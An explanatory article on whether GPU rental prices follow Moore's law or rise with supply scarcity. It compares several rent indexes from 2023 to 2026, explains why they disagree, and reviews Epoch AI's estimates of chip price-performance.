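# Will GPU rental prices fall with Moore's law or rise with supply bottlenecks?

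## What is a GPU-hour, and what does Moore's law say about its price?

Companies that train and run large AI models rent much of their computing power by the hour. They rent graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally designed to draw images for video games that now do most of the arithmetic in AI models. A GPU-hour is the use of one GPU for one hour. Its price is the rent, not the price of buying the chip, and is an input to nearly every estimate of what AI costs to build and use.

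Forecasts of AI costs have usually assumed that computing gets cheaper every year, as it mostly has since the 1960s. People often call this expectation Moore's law. But rents for Nvidia's main AI chips rose through most of 2026, including those for the H100, a 2022 model that has much faster successors. Some observers think the shortage is temporary and rents will fall again. Others think that chip factories, memory makers and power grids can't keep up with demand, and that rents will stay high or rise further.

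Nvidia's data-centre chips, from oldest to newest, are the A100, H100, H200, B200, B300 and Rubin. The H100 and H200 belong to the Hopper generation, and the B200 and B300 belong to the Blackwell generation. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium are rival chips. "Accelerator" covers all of these.

### What the renter gets, and from whom

A rented GPU sits in somebody else's data centre, and the renter uses it over a network. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview from early 2026, Dylan Patel, who runs the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, listed the provider's costs that rent has to cover: the chip, the server around it, networking, the building, spare parts, technicians to swap them in, and credit. He put the total for an H100 at $1.40 an hour for a provider that buys at volume and spreads the cost over five years.

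A GPU-hour also can't be stored, which makes it more like a night in a hotel than a barrel of oil. If an H100 sits idle this afternoon, nobody can sell those hours next month.

Financial exchanges have nonetheless tried to treat the GPU-hour as a commodity, and their filings define the unit precisely. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) describes planned contracts that would let traders lock in future rents for the H100 and B200. Each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, or one chip running around the clock for an average month. Prices are in dollars and cents per GPU-hour, and the contracts settle in cash, so no one delivers any computing. At a rent of $2 per GPU-hour, one contract represents $1,460 of computing. CME planned to launch the contracts in October 2026 but could not get regulatory approval in time, Campbell reported in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures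 Push Stalls at the CFTC*.

In its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), the CFTC, which oversees American futures markets, describes the underlying good as access to hardware that the buyer does not own, and notes that its price varies with provider, region and contract structure. An hour on one company's H100 may therefore be a poor substitute for an hour on another's. The CFTC's preliminary view is that computing may not yet be standardised enough to behave like the goods that usually underlie futures.

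Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out GPUs along with other cloud services. Cloud companies of this size are called hyperscalers. Smaller companies that mainly rent out GPUs, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are called neoclouds. The largest customers are AI developers. According to Patel, OpenAI rents from Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave, among others, while Anthropic long rented only from Google and Amazon before it had to look for other providers.

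The same GPU-hour can be rented more than once. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) describes hyperscalers that rent whole clusters from neoclouds and rent them on to AI developers. The neocloud can then borrow cheaply because its customer has excellent credit, and the hyperscaler takes a share of the revenue. Some renters have also divided their clusters and sublet them. Sometimes there is no quoted rent. For example, Amazon can run Anthropic's models on its own chips, sell the output to its own customers and share the revenue with Anthropic.

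### On-demand, spot and contract rent

On-demand rent is the posted price for capacity that customers can start and stop renting at will. According to SemiAnalysis, providers hold this price fixed while occupancy, the share of hours in which the chips are rented, varies, and they change it only when the chips stand empty or sell out completely. A chart of on-demand rents is therefore flat for long stretches and then jumps, and the market can tighten considerably without any change in posted prices.

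Spot rent is the price of GPU capacity that the provider may take back when a better-paying or committed customer wants it. Spot capacity suits work that can stop and restart.

Providers and customers negotiate contract rent privately, for a fixed term of months or years. According to SemiAnalysis, smaller AI companies mostly sign contracts of one to three years. Large AI developers dominate the four- and five-year contracts, which often cover 50 or 100 megawatts each, or roughly 24,000 to 48,000 Blackwell GPUs. Providers like these long contracts because they can borrow against them.

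Most of the money is in contracts, according to both SemiAnalysis and the CFTC, though SemiAnalysis relies on its own surveys and on deals it helps to arrange, and the CFTC describes this as a preliminary understanding. The prices listed on public websites therefore cover the smaller part of the market. A contract also fixes the rent on the day of signing. Patel says that more than 98% of CoreWeave's computing is on terms of over three years, so a jump in the market rent this month barely changes what its existing customers pay. A price such as "$2 for an H100" means little without the length of the contract and the date it was signed.

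### Three prices that are easy to confuse

Arguments about whether computing is getting cheaper often go wrong because the two sides have different prices in mind.

One way to track the price of a GPU-hour is to follow the rent of a single chip model, such as the H100, over time. The hardware stays the same, so any change in the rent comes from the market.

Another is the purchase price of a chip, which itself has more than one meaning. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, uses $28,000 for an H100 bought in 2024, counting only the chip module. Latent Space, a newsletter on AI engineering, put the cost of getting an H100 into service that year at $50,000 or more, not counting electricity and cooling.

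Then there is the cost of a fixed amount of computation, which is what a developer with a job to do really cares about. The usual measure of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. For a renter,

cost of a job = rent × FLOP in the job ÷ (3,600 × peak FLOP per second × utilisation)

where 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour and utilisation is the share of the chip's peak speed that the job achieves. Take a training run of 10^24 FLOP on H100s, which can do about 10^15 FLOP per second at peak, and suppose utilisation of 40%. The run needs about 694,000 GPU-hours. At $2 each, that comes to $1.4 million.

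If a newer chip is three times as fast and rents for $4 an hour, the hourly rent is twice as high, but the same job costs about $0.9 million, a third less. A chip's purchase price can likewise rise while the cost of computation falls. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell product, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and has roughly 200 times the performance. Computing speed per dollar of purchase price, called price-performance, rose about 37-fold.

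### What Moore wrote

Moore's law was originally about the number of components on a chip, not any of these three prices. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, asked how many components (transistors, resistors and so on) a manufacturer should put on one chip to make each component as cheap as possible. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, but past a certain number, so many chips come out defective that the cost per component rises again. In 1965 the cheapest point was at about 50 components. Moore observed that this number had roughly doubled every year and expected the doubling to continue for at least ten more years, reaching 65,000 by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he based this projection on a line through only five data points.

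In his article, Moore expected the manufacturing cost per component to fall to a tenth within five years, or by about 37% a year. But a component's manufacturing cost is quite different from the price people pay for computing.

Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, analyzed the trend in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975). He attributed the roughly 65,000-fold growth in components per chip since 1959 to chips about 20 times larger in area, finer lines that fit about 32 times as many components into the same area, and a further factor of about 100 from cleverer circuit and device design. He thought design could contribute another factor of four at most, so he predicted that growth would slow by the end of the decade to about one doubling every two years.

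Popular versions of Moore's law are less precise. In *Measuring Moore's Law*, Flamm (2020) traces the often-quoted doubling time of 18 months to memory chips, whose makers released a new generation with four times the capacity every three years. In its *Press Kit*, Intel says the number of transistors doubles every two years "with minimal rise in cost". The phrase about cost adds an economic claim to an engineering one, and that claim needs its own argument.

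### From components to rents

Flamm, an economist, supplies that argument with an identity:

cost per transistor = cost of processing a given area of good silicon ÷ number of transistors in that area

From the 1970s to the mid-1990s, a new generation of manufacturing technology arrived about every three years and doubled the number of transistors that fit in a given area. Processing costs per area rose only slowly over the long run, mainly because chipmakers occasionally moved to larger silicon wafers. If those costs had stayed constant, the cost of a transistor would have halved every three years, a fall of 21% a year. When new generations began to arrive every two years, the implied fall increased to almost 30% a year. Flamm dates the last move to larger wafers to around 2002 and the end of the two-year pace to 2014.

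Even if the cost of a transistor fell steadily, GPU rents might not. For rents to fall too, designers would have to turn extra transistors into extra useful arithmetic, and Nvidia would have to pass its savings on to buyers. Electricity, buildings and networking would have to get cheaper per unit of computation or be a small part of the bill. Providers would also have to compete hard enough to keep rents close to costs.

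Forecasters usually skip the first two of these conditions by starting from price-performance, which already reflects both chip design and Nvidia's pricing. Suppose that the price-performance of new chips doubles every T years, and that the market price of a unit of computation falls in step. Then after t years that price is 2^(−t/T) times what it was. Suppose also that renters pay equally for equal computation, whichever chip does the work. An H100 does as many operations per hour as it ever did, so its rent must fall in the same proportion:

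rent after t years = rent today × 2^(−t/T)

Setting t to one year gives the yearly fall, 1 − 2^(−1/T). The table applies it to an H100 that rents for $2 today.

| Price-performance doubles every | Yearly fall in rent | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 years | 33% | $1.33 | $0.59 | $0.26 |
| 2 years | 29% | $1.41 | $0.71 | $0.35 |
| 2.5 years | 24% | $1.52 | $0.87 | $0.50 |

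The two-year figure is Moore's 1975 pace applied to price-performance. Epoch AI measured the other two, finding 1.7 years for AI chips sold since 2023 and, in an older study, roughly 2.5 years for GPUs released between 2006 and 2021.

Patel attributes a rougher version of this forecast to other people. An H100 worth $2 an hour in 2024 would be worth $1 in 2026, when Blackwell chips are plentiful, and $0.70 in 2027, when Rubin chips are plentiful too. These prices nearly match the two-year row of the table.

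Actual rents are less regular than the formula. New chips come in generations, so rents should drop in steps. A chip's value to renters also depends on the work. SemiAnalysis reports that the largest models run best on the newest linked systems, while H100s are still the best value for some training work. Rents have a floor, because owners will switch off an old chip once its rent no longer covers its electricity and space.

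### The rival claim

The rival claim is that when supply cannot grow quickly, rent depends on what the last buyer will pay, not on what chips cost to make. In a hypothetical market, providers have 900 H100s to rent, each of which costs them $1.40 an hour. Some customers want 600 of them and would pay up to $5 an hour, others want 400 and would pay up to $3, and a last group wants 500 and would pay up to $2. At $2, customers want 1,500 chips in total, so the rent rises until the last group gives up. It settles at $3, the most that the customer renting the 900th chip will pay.

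Nvidia might then release a chip that does the same work for $0.70 an hour. If the factories can deliver only enough of them to do the work of 50 H100s, the total supply is equivalent to 950 H100s and the rent stays at $3. The owners of the new chips keep the difference. If the new chips do the work of 300 H100s, the rent drops to $2. Competition pushes it down towards $0.70, as the formula requires, only when supply exceeds the total demand of 1,500. Demand can also change the rent without any change in the hardware. If better AI software makes an hour of computing worth $4 to the middle group, the original 900 chips rent for $4.

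Patel grants that if Nvidia could build unlimited numbers of Rubin chips, the rent of an H100 would fall according to the formula. Since Nvidia can't, Patel thinks the rent depends on what a customer can earn with the chip. Patel says an H100 produces more text, of much higher quality, when running GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from 2026, than when running the older GPT-4, and concludes that the chip is worth more than it was three years earlier.

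Renters may pay the same price for the same amount of computation under both the Moore's law and scarcity accounts. The accounts differ on whether that price follows the cost of new chips. Under scarcity it doesn't have to, so a developer can pay more per FLOP even in a year when price-performance has improved. The scarcity account also gives no yearly percentage to compare with the 24% to 33% in the table. Under that account, rents can rise or fall, depending on how fast new chips come into service and how fast customers find profitable uses for them.

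## How have GPU rents moved since 2023?

In the first half of 2023, companies that rented H100s on one-year contracts paid about $3.05 an hour for each chip. The rent had fallen to $1.70 by October 2025 and climbed back to $2.40 by April 2026. Other GPU rents moved differently. In spring 2026, one index of B200 rents fell while another doubled over roughly the same weeks.

There is no official price to settle such disagreements. CF Benchmarks (2026), a firm that calculates price indexes for financial markets, wrote in July 2026 that no single rules-based reference price for renting H100s was widely established, and launched an index. The history of rents therefore comes from private firms that measure different things, and some of these firms have a commercial interest in the market.

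### The fall, from 2023 to October 2025

SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* contains the longest public series. In its survey of one-year H100 contracts, the middle half of rents ranged from $2.70 to $3.40 in the first half of 2023, when H100s were new and hard to get. SemiAnalysis describes 2023 and 2024 as a period of shortage in which server makers raised their margins and server prices spiked.

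Contract rents fell only slightly over the next year, to between $2.50 and $3.10 in early 2024. They then dropped quickly, to between $2.20 and $2.50 in the second quarter of 2024 and between $1.90 and $2.10 by the end of that year.

Customers who didn't commit for a year paid far more at first, but their rents fell further. SemiAnalysis also publishes a composite index, an hourly average that combines many providers' market prices with the contract survey and gives extra weight to the hyperscalers. For the H100, the index averaged $6.62 in the second half of 2023, more than twice the contract rent. It fell to $3.91 by the end of 2024 and $2.79 in July 2025.

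Other evidence from 2025 also shows prices falling. Silicon Data, a New York company, launched a daily H100 index that May. It recorded an average of $2.36 for June, down from $3.06 some months earlier, according to AI CERTs, a certification company. Amazon also cut its posted GPU prices that year. Silicon Data's founder, Carmen Li, recalled in theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that prices fell across all chips in 2025, and that people asked why anyone needed an index for something that would get cheaper forever.

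H100 rents began to fall before the chip's successor, Blackwell, was widely available. SemiAnalysis' *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy*, written before Blackwell was deployed, reported meaningful declines in on-demand H100 rents within a single month. Renters may have been unwilling to pay 2023 prices with a better chip on the way, but the supply of H100s had also grown. According to SemiAnalysis, before late 2025 providers had plenty of chips, several neoclouds competed for each customer, and owners cared most about keeping their machines rented until the next generation arrived. Both the Moore's law account and the scarcity account predict falling rents in such a market.

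Rents also fell at close to the rate Moore's law would suggest. The midpoint of the contract range fell from $3.05 to $1.70 in about two and a half years, or 21% a year. The usual doubling times for price-performance imply a fall of 24% to 33% a year. The composite index fell by roughly 38% a year between late 2023 and July 2025, though it started well above what contract customers were paying. In October 2025, there was still little reason to doubt that H100 rents followed Moore's law.

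### The rise, from late 2025

According to SemiAnalysis, demand for H100s held firm in late 2025 and in many cases strengthened. Most people in the market had expected rents for H100s and other Hopper chips to drop considerably once Blackwell chips arrived in volume.

Contract rents in the survey barely changed through January 2026, when the range was $1.50–$2.05. The range then rose to $1.80–$2.35 in February and $2.00–$2.70 in March. Its midpoint increased by 38% from October to March, from $1.70 to $2.35, mostly in the last two months. In April the midpoint rose only about another 2%.

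SemiAnalysis found conditions tighter than these numbers suggest. When its staff looked for 64 Hopper GPUs, a small order, half the providers they asked had sold out. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September 2026. Server makers had also raised prices after memory costs soared, which led some operators to delay or abandon new clusters.

SemiAnalysis also heard of H100 contracts renewed at the same rent the parties had set two or three years earlier. If rents had halved every two years, those customers would have renewed at a discount of 50% to 65%. Under Moore's law, a rent of $3.05 in early 2023 would have fallen to between $0.90 and $1.33 by April 2026, depending on the doubling time, but the midpoint in the survey was $2.40.

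Rents for newer chips rose too. Li told theCUBE that on-demand rents at neoclouds had risen 15% to 20% since January 2026 for the A100, H100 and B200. Ornn, a startup that runs a marketplace for computing, publishes an index based on completed trades. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz reported that the index's B200 price rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 about six weeks later. TechNews' *輝達 B200 租賃報價回落 Kalshi 交易員：難回前高* (2026) reported that the price reached a record $6.11 on 30 May and then fell. Traders on Kalshi, a prediction market, doubted that it would pass that peak.

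In Silicon Data's figures, the H100 rent rose 57% over the year to late November 2026, reaching $3.08, which implies about $1.96 a year earlier. The B200 rent went from $4.59 to $7.21, also up 57%, so a B200 cost about 2.3 times as much as an H100 at both ends of the year. If Blackwell chips such as the B200 had been pushing H100s out of the market, H100 rents should have fallen relative to B200 rents, but in these figures they did not.

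Ornn's prices show a different pattern for the two generations. Both chips became more expensive over those six weeks of spring, but the B200's price rose more. Its premium over the H200 grew from $0.28 an hour to $1.80, according to Tunguz. Subtracting that premium from the B200 price puts the H200 at about $2.03 an hour at the start and $3.15 at the end.

H100 rents were still rising slowly in October. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that an index of completed rentals at neoclouds was 4.6% higher than 30 days before, though it had fallen 1.8% in the latest week. Sellers began to cut rents in November. *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* (The Information) reports unsold servers, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes SpaceX cutting its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11.

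The table below includes two more sources. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026), compiled for the technology research site AIMultiple, uses posted prices. GPU Markets' *Decomposing the B200 curve* (2026) uses listings on open neocloud marketplaces.

| Date | Index | Chip | Type of rent | Dollars per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | SemiAnalysis, survey | H100 | One-year contract | 2.70–3.40 |
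| Second half of 2023 | SemiAnalysis, composite | H100 | Posted prices and contracts mixed | 6.62 |
| April–June 2024 | SemiAnalysis, survey | H100 | One-year contract | 2.20–2.50 |
| April–June 2024 | SemiAnalysis, price history | H100 | On-demand | 3.90 |
| October–December 2024 | SemiAnalysis, survey | H100 | One-year contract | 1.90–2.10 |
| June 2025 | Silicon Data | H100 | Standardised rental price | 2.36 |
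| October 2025 | SemiAnalysis, survey | H100 | One-year contract | 1.45–1.95 |
| October 2025 | SemiAnalysis, composite | H100 | Posted prices and contracts mixed | 2.84 |
| Late November 2025 | Silicon Data | B200 | Standardised rental price | 4.59 |
| Early March 2026 | Ornn | B200 | Spot, completed trades | 2.31 |
| March 2026 | SemiAnalysis, survey | H100 | One-year contract | 2.00–2.70 |
| March 2026 | SemiAnalysis, composite | H100 | Posted prices and contracts mixed | 2.80 |
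| April 2026 | SemiAnalysis, composite | B200 | Market prices, no contract survey | 3.68 |
| April 2026 | GPU Markets | B200 | Spot, listed prices | 5.88 |
| April 2026 | Ornn | B200 | Spot, completed trades | 4.95 |
| 30 May 2026 | Ornn | B200 | Spot, completed trades | 6.11 |
| 16 October 2026 | Neocloud index in EconoTimes | H100 | Completed rentals | 2.74 |
| November 2026 | Sarı | H100 | On-demand, posted prices | 3.92 |
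| November 2026 | Sarı | B200 | On-demand, posted prices | 7.99 |
| Late November 2026 | Silicon Data | H100 | Standardised rental price | 3.08 |
| Late November 2026 | Silicon Data | B200 | Standardised rental price | 7.21 |

Figures from different indexes can't be combined into one series. Silicon Data put the B200 at $4.59 in November 2025, and Ornn put it at $2.31 in March 2026. Combining the two would make the rent appear to have halved over the winter, when customers were struggling to find any chips.

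### How the index makers get their numbers

For its contract series, SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers of computing each month. It reports the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile and checks it against transactions. Private contract terms rarely become public, so a survey is one of the few ways to learn them. The quoted rents assume that the customer pays 25% in advance, so they look somewhat cheaper than they are when compared with prices that require no prepayment. Respondents also know that the results will influence the market they trade in, and SemiAnalysis arranges rentals between AI developers and neoclouds.

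Ornn's index uses completed trades. a16z crypto's *Investing in Ornn* contrasts this approach with "scraped list prices", though a16z crypto has an interest in the comparison because it led Ornn's $33 million seed round. Completed trades show what buyers actually paid, which list prices may not, but an index based on them depends on which trades its maker can observe. Ornn's $2.31 for a B200 in early March was slightly lower than the $2.35 that SemiAnalysis found for a one-year contract on the much slower H100, so it probably wasn't the general price of a B200. A few cheap trades may have pulled the starting figure down, in which case part of the 114% rise that followed was a return to normal.

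Ornn also has a stake in the market it measures. Its co-founder Wayne Nelms told theCUBE that the company runs both an exchange for buyers and sellers of computing and a data business that produces the index. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes a marketplace that gathers capacity from public clouds and neoclouds, with a secondary market attached. Ornn's founders want lenders and investors to use futures that settle against the index, so a lot of money could eventually depend on an index calculated by a company that also handles the trades.

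Silicon Data's index draws on a much larger pool of prices, which the company put at 3.5 million data points from rental platforms worldwide at launch (Silicon Data, 2025). H100s come in several versions, and providers bundle them with different processors, memory and networks. The company adjusts for these differences to estimate the price of a standard H100. AIM Research's *Silicon Data's Pitch to Make AI Costs Predictable* lists hyperscalers, neoclouds and private infrastructure providers among the index's sources.

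The adjustment makes different offers comparable, but it also makes the published figure partly dependent on a model. Li has another business in the same market, Compute Exchange, which sells refurbished GPUs, and the trading firms DRW and Jump led Silicon Data's seed funding. These ties aren't evidence that anyone has skewed the figures, and data from brokers and traders is useful because they see deals that outsiders don't. But three of the main sources for the 2026 rise are firms that gain when people trade computing more actively.

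Sarı instead uses posted prices, which exclude privately negotiated contracts. The November 2026 edition covers 17 GPU models at 75 providers. For each model, Sarı takes the median of each provider's weekly prices for the month, then the median across providers, so a large hyperscaler counts as much as a tiny reseller.

SemiAnalysis does nearly the opposite in its composite index, giving hyperscalers more weight than neoclouds and marketplaces. Each provider supplies at most one price an hour. SemiAnalysis rejects inputs that jump implausibly, and when a source misses an hour, it carries over that source's last price for a limited time. Only the H100 composite includes the contract survey, so the A100 and B200 composites rely on market prices alone.

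On 1 December 2026, S&P Global announced daily GPU prices from Platts, its division that publishes benchmark prices for oil, gas and electricity. *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品* (吳, 2026) lists 16 of these assessments. They cover on-demand and interruptible service for the H100, H200, B200 and B300, with prices per GPU-hour and per million output tokens. Pricing the two types of service separately removes a common source of confusion. The new prices can serve as a standard only after cloud companies, business customers and traders adopt them.

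### Why readings for the same chip disagree

In early December 2026, published readings of the hourly rent for one B200 ranged from $6.62 to $8.92, a gap of 35%. Differences in method are large enough to explain this gap without any errors.

Posted prices tend to be higher than the prices of completed rentals. In mid-October EconoTimes reported $2.74 for completed H100 rentals and a median of $3.53 for advertised on-demand rents, from 36 listings at 34 providers. The two samples covered different providers and slightly different days, so the comparison is rough. If the same ratio held for B200s, a posted price of $8.92 would correspond to about $6.92 in completed rentals, which would account for most of the gap between $8.92 and $6.62. The index of completed rentals also gives more weight to large rentals, and large customers can usually negotiate a discount.

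Rents also depend on the terms of the rental. In November 2026, Sarı found that a provider's spot rent for the newest chips was typically about 46% below its own on-demand rent. For the B300, the median rent was $5.02 for customers who reserved for a fixed term and $9.32 on demand. That gap is also about 46%, but the two medians come from different sets of providers, so it isn't the discount that a single customer would get. An index that includes even a modest share of spot or reserved prices will be well below one that excludes them.

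A rent index also depends on which providers it includes. On 5 November 2026, posted rents for an H200 ranged from $2.09 at Beam, a small provider, to $13.78 at Microsoft Azure. In an earlier edition from May, Sarı reported that hyperscalers listed the same GPU at three to six times the lowest neocloud price. Weighting therefore has a large effect. Suppose an index has only three H200 prices: Beam's $2.09, Azure's $13.78 and a third provider's $4.61. The median is $4.61, but a weighted mean that gives Azure half the weight and each of the others a quarter is $8.57.

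The indexes also moved in opposite directions, which is harder to explain. GPU Markets found that listed B200 spot rents fell from about $6.66 to $5.88 an hour between mid-March and mid-April 2026, and by 28% over six months. Ornn's B200 price more than doubled between early March and late April. SemiAnalysis reported that customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for B200 spot capacity at Amazon in the same period.

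GPU Markets compared listed prices with CoreWeave's order book and attributed the fall in its index to customers moving from open marketplaces to contracts, rather than to the chip becoming obsolete. That is possible, because customers who fear being left without chips look for a commitment, and the remaining listings may be those nobody wanted to sign for. But the index was little known, still at version 0.1, and disagreed with every other series from that spring. It is better evidence that open listings can be unrepresentative than that most customers paid less.

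### Why posted prices move late and in jumps

SemiAnalysis' own data contain a similar puzzle. Between October 2025 and March 2026, its one-year H100 contract rent rose 38%, while its H100 composite fell from $2.84 to $2.80. The composite therefore didn't reflect the tightest market in years.

Part of the reason is that on-demand prices stay fixed while occupancy varies. Suppose a neocloud has 1,000 H100s, posts a price of $2.60 and has rented out 700 of them. If demand grows by 40%, it rents out 980 chips and earns much more revenue, but still charges $2.60. If demand then grows by another 10%, customers want 1,078 chips, which is more than the neocloud has. It then raises the price, perhaps straight to $3.20, so the price rises by 23% in a day after staying flat during the first 40% of demand growth.

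The SemiAnalysis price history looks much like this, except that from February 2026 it lists "Sold Out" instead of a price. On-demand H100 rents ranged from $2.20 to $3.00 in every month from October 2025 to January 2026. Many existing customers kept their on-demand machines even when providers raised prices, so new customers couldn't rent at the posted rate or at a somewhat higher one. Amazon, Nebius, Runpod and Lambda all raised their list prices during the upswing, which confirms that the market had tightened but doesn't reliably show when.

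Contract rents respond sooner than posted prices because buyers and sellers negotiate each deal afresh. SemiAnalysis thinks posted prices often change only after contract rents do. It considers one-year contracts the most sensitive indicator because they attract both ordinary businesses and large AI developers that have run out of capacity elsewhere.

The way the composite is built may make it lag prices further. Hyperscalers carry the most weight. A rule that rejects implausible jumps keeps out faulty data, but on-demand prices do move in jumps, so a strict enough rule could reject a real increase. SemiAnalysis also moves gradually from each survey result to the next.

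These delays also occur when rents fall. A provider with idle machines can first offer private discounts to customers who sign contracts, and cut its public price months later. Posted prices may therefore stay high after contract rents have started to drop.

### The cards that got cheaper

Rents for the oldest GPUs kept falling, while rents for newer ones rose. Sarı groups GPUs by age and tracks the median on-demand rent of each group. For cards released before 2020, such as the V100 and P100, it fell from $1.77 in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026, or by about 22% a year. Over the same period, it rose from $1.35 to $1.60 for cards released from 2020 to 2023, and from $2.12 to $5.45 for those released since 2024.

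Sarı warns that each median uses whatever listings are present that month, and that providers, versions and models change. The May 2026 edition covered 52 providers and the November edition 75. If we ignore these changes, Moore's law still seems to hold for old chips, while new ones seem to have become more than twice as expensive to rent.

The newest group shows how much the arrival of new models can change a group's median rent. In November, the median rents of its four members were $9.32 for the B300, $7.99 for the B200, $2.92 for AMD's MI300X and $0.72 for the RTX 5090, a gaming card. The reported group median of $5.45 is the midpoint between the middle two, $2.92 and $7.99. In October 2024, neither the B300 nor the RTX 5090 was on sale, and hardly any B200s were, so the starting figure of $2.12 probably reflects the MI300X almost alone. If so, the MI300X's rent rose by 38%, and the rest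 of the group's 157% increase came from the arrival of more expensive models.

The middle group has a different weakness because its median counts each model equally, however many units customers rent. The group includes the H100 and H200 but also small cards such as the L4 and the RTX 4090. In November its median was $1.60, the rent of the L40S, a mid-range card. The H100 rented for $3.92, and that rent could have doubled or fallen by a third without changing the median.

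The same effect could lower the oldest group's median price without any provider cutting a price. If five providers rent out an old card at $0.50, $0.60, $1.80, $2.50 and $3.00, the median is $1.80. If the two most expensive providers then retire their machines, the median falls to $0.60, even though the other three charge the same as before. Something like this may have happened to the pre-2020 cards. Hyperscalers charge several times as much as small neoclouds for the same GPU, and Sarı notes that mostly small, community-run providers still offer these cards. Separating price cuts from withdrawals would require following the same card at the same provider. Sarı matches prices by card and provider to calculate spot discounts, but not to calculate the group medians.

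It is also plausible that V100 rents really fell. In November 2026 a V100 rented for $0.99 and an A100 for $1.94. Li had reported rising A100 rents earlier that year, so the 2026 shortage affected chips at least as old as the A100, which was released in 2020. If rents for the V100, one generation older, fell anyway, then even a severe shortage doesn't keep up the rent of every old chip, and H100 owners can't count on scarcity to keep up theirs indefinitely.

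## Does a dollar buy more computing each year?

Companies that buy AI chips got more computing per dollar each year until at least the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that from 2023 the average dollar they spent bought about 49% more computing speed each year. But the price of renting a fixed amount of computation rose by more than half between November 2025 and November 2026, on both H100s and B200s, according to Silicon Data's figures.

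### What the average dollar bought

In its 2026 study, Epoch AI combined sales and price estimates for 24 chip models from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. For each quarter, it divided the total performance of the chips sold by the total amount spent on them:

average performance per dollar = Σ (performance × units sold) ÷ Σ (price × units sold)

Both sums include all the models, and prices are in 2025 dollars. Performance means peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. Chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, and multiplying by the bits corrects for this. An H100, for example, does about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit ones, so its performance is the same in both cases.

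The average weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it. In the last quarter of 2025, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought 5.9 times as much performance as a dollar spent on H100s, but the v6e accounted for less than 3% of spending. A dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300, which accounted for 53% of spending, bought 2.3 times as much as a dollar spent on H100s. The average for all chips was also 2.3. The table gives this average for selected quarters, calculated from Epoch AI's figures for each chip.

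| Quarter | Average performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) | Blackwell's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2023 | 0.92 | 0% |
| April–June 2024 | 0.98 | 0% |
| October–December 2024 | 1.29 | 20% |
| April–June 2025 | 1.96 | 60% |
| July–September 2025 | 2.27 | 72% |
| October–December 2025 | 2.32 | 79% |

The 49% is the slope of a trend line through all 12 quarters, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Growth never stayed near that rate for long. The average rose about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as most spending shifted to Blackwell chips. By the last quarter of 2025 it had almost stopped rising again, because most buyers had already switched.

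A trend that depends so much on one change of GPU generation is a weak basis for forecasting. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40% a year, or a doubling roughly every two years. But a much longer comparison supports the higher rate, as the 37-fold improvement from the P100 in 2016 to the GB300 in 2025 also works out at about 49% a year.

American export rules partly explain the flat stretch before mid-2024. To comply with them, Nvidia sold a slowed-down chip in China, the H20, which gave about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. Without the H20, average performance per dollar would have risen by about 15% between early 2023 and the second quarter of 2024, instead of 6%.

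Buyers who kept buying the same chip gained little. In Epoch AI's data, the H100's price fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. After inflation, a dollar spent on H100s bought 25% more computing in 2025 than in 2023. The study uses a single price for each of the other chips, so it misses any later discounts or mark-ups.

The study also has limits that affect how far it applies to rents:

- It uses peak speeds from specification sheets. What a job achieves depends on its software, memory and networking.
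- The prices cover the chip module, without the server, the network or the electricity. If a Blackwell chip needs more expensive equipment around it, relative to its own price, than an H100 does, the study overstates the gain.
- It counts chips when they are sold. Some of them may spend months waiting for a data centre.
- Google and Amazon design chips for their own use, so Epoch AI counts what they pay their manufacturing partners. Nvidia's prices include its much larger profit margin. This makes Google's and Amazon's chips look better than they would to an outside buyer.

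The difference in how the study prices Google's and Amazon's chips has a fairly small effect on the average. Leaving out Google's TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 lowers the average for the last quarter of 2025 by about 6%, though the calculation still includes some other Google chips.

Inflation also makes a small difference. Providers quote rents in dollars that aren't adjusted for inflation, and without that adjustment price-performance grew by 45% a year. If rents followed price-performance exactly, as the formula for the predicted fall assumes, they would drop by 31% a year.

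### Why older estimates are slower

In 2022, Epoch AI studied 470 GPU models that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021. It found that speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% interval 2.24 to 2.72 years), which is growth of about 33% a year. The study concluded that a doubling time of two years was too aggressive, but the estimate for 2023 to 2025 is 1.7 years.

One reason for the gap is that the older study counts every model once, regardless of how many units were sold. Most of the 470 models were never important for AI. For the 26 that researchers used in well-known AI systems, the doubling time was 2.07 years, with an interval of 1.54 to 3.13. The newer estimate of 1.7 years falls within that range, so the two studies may not disagree about AI chips.

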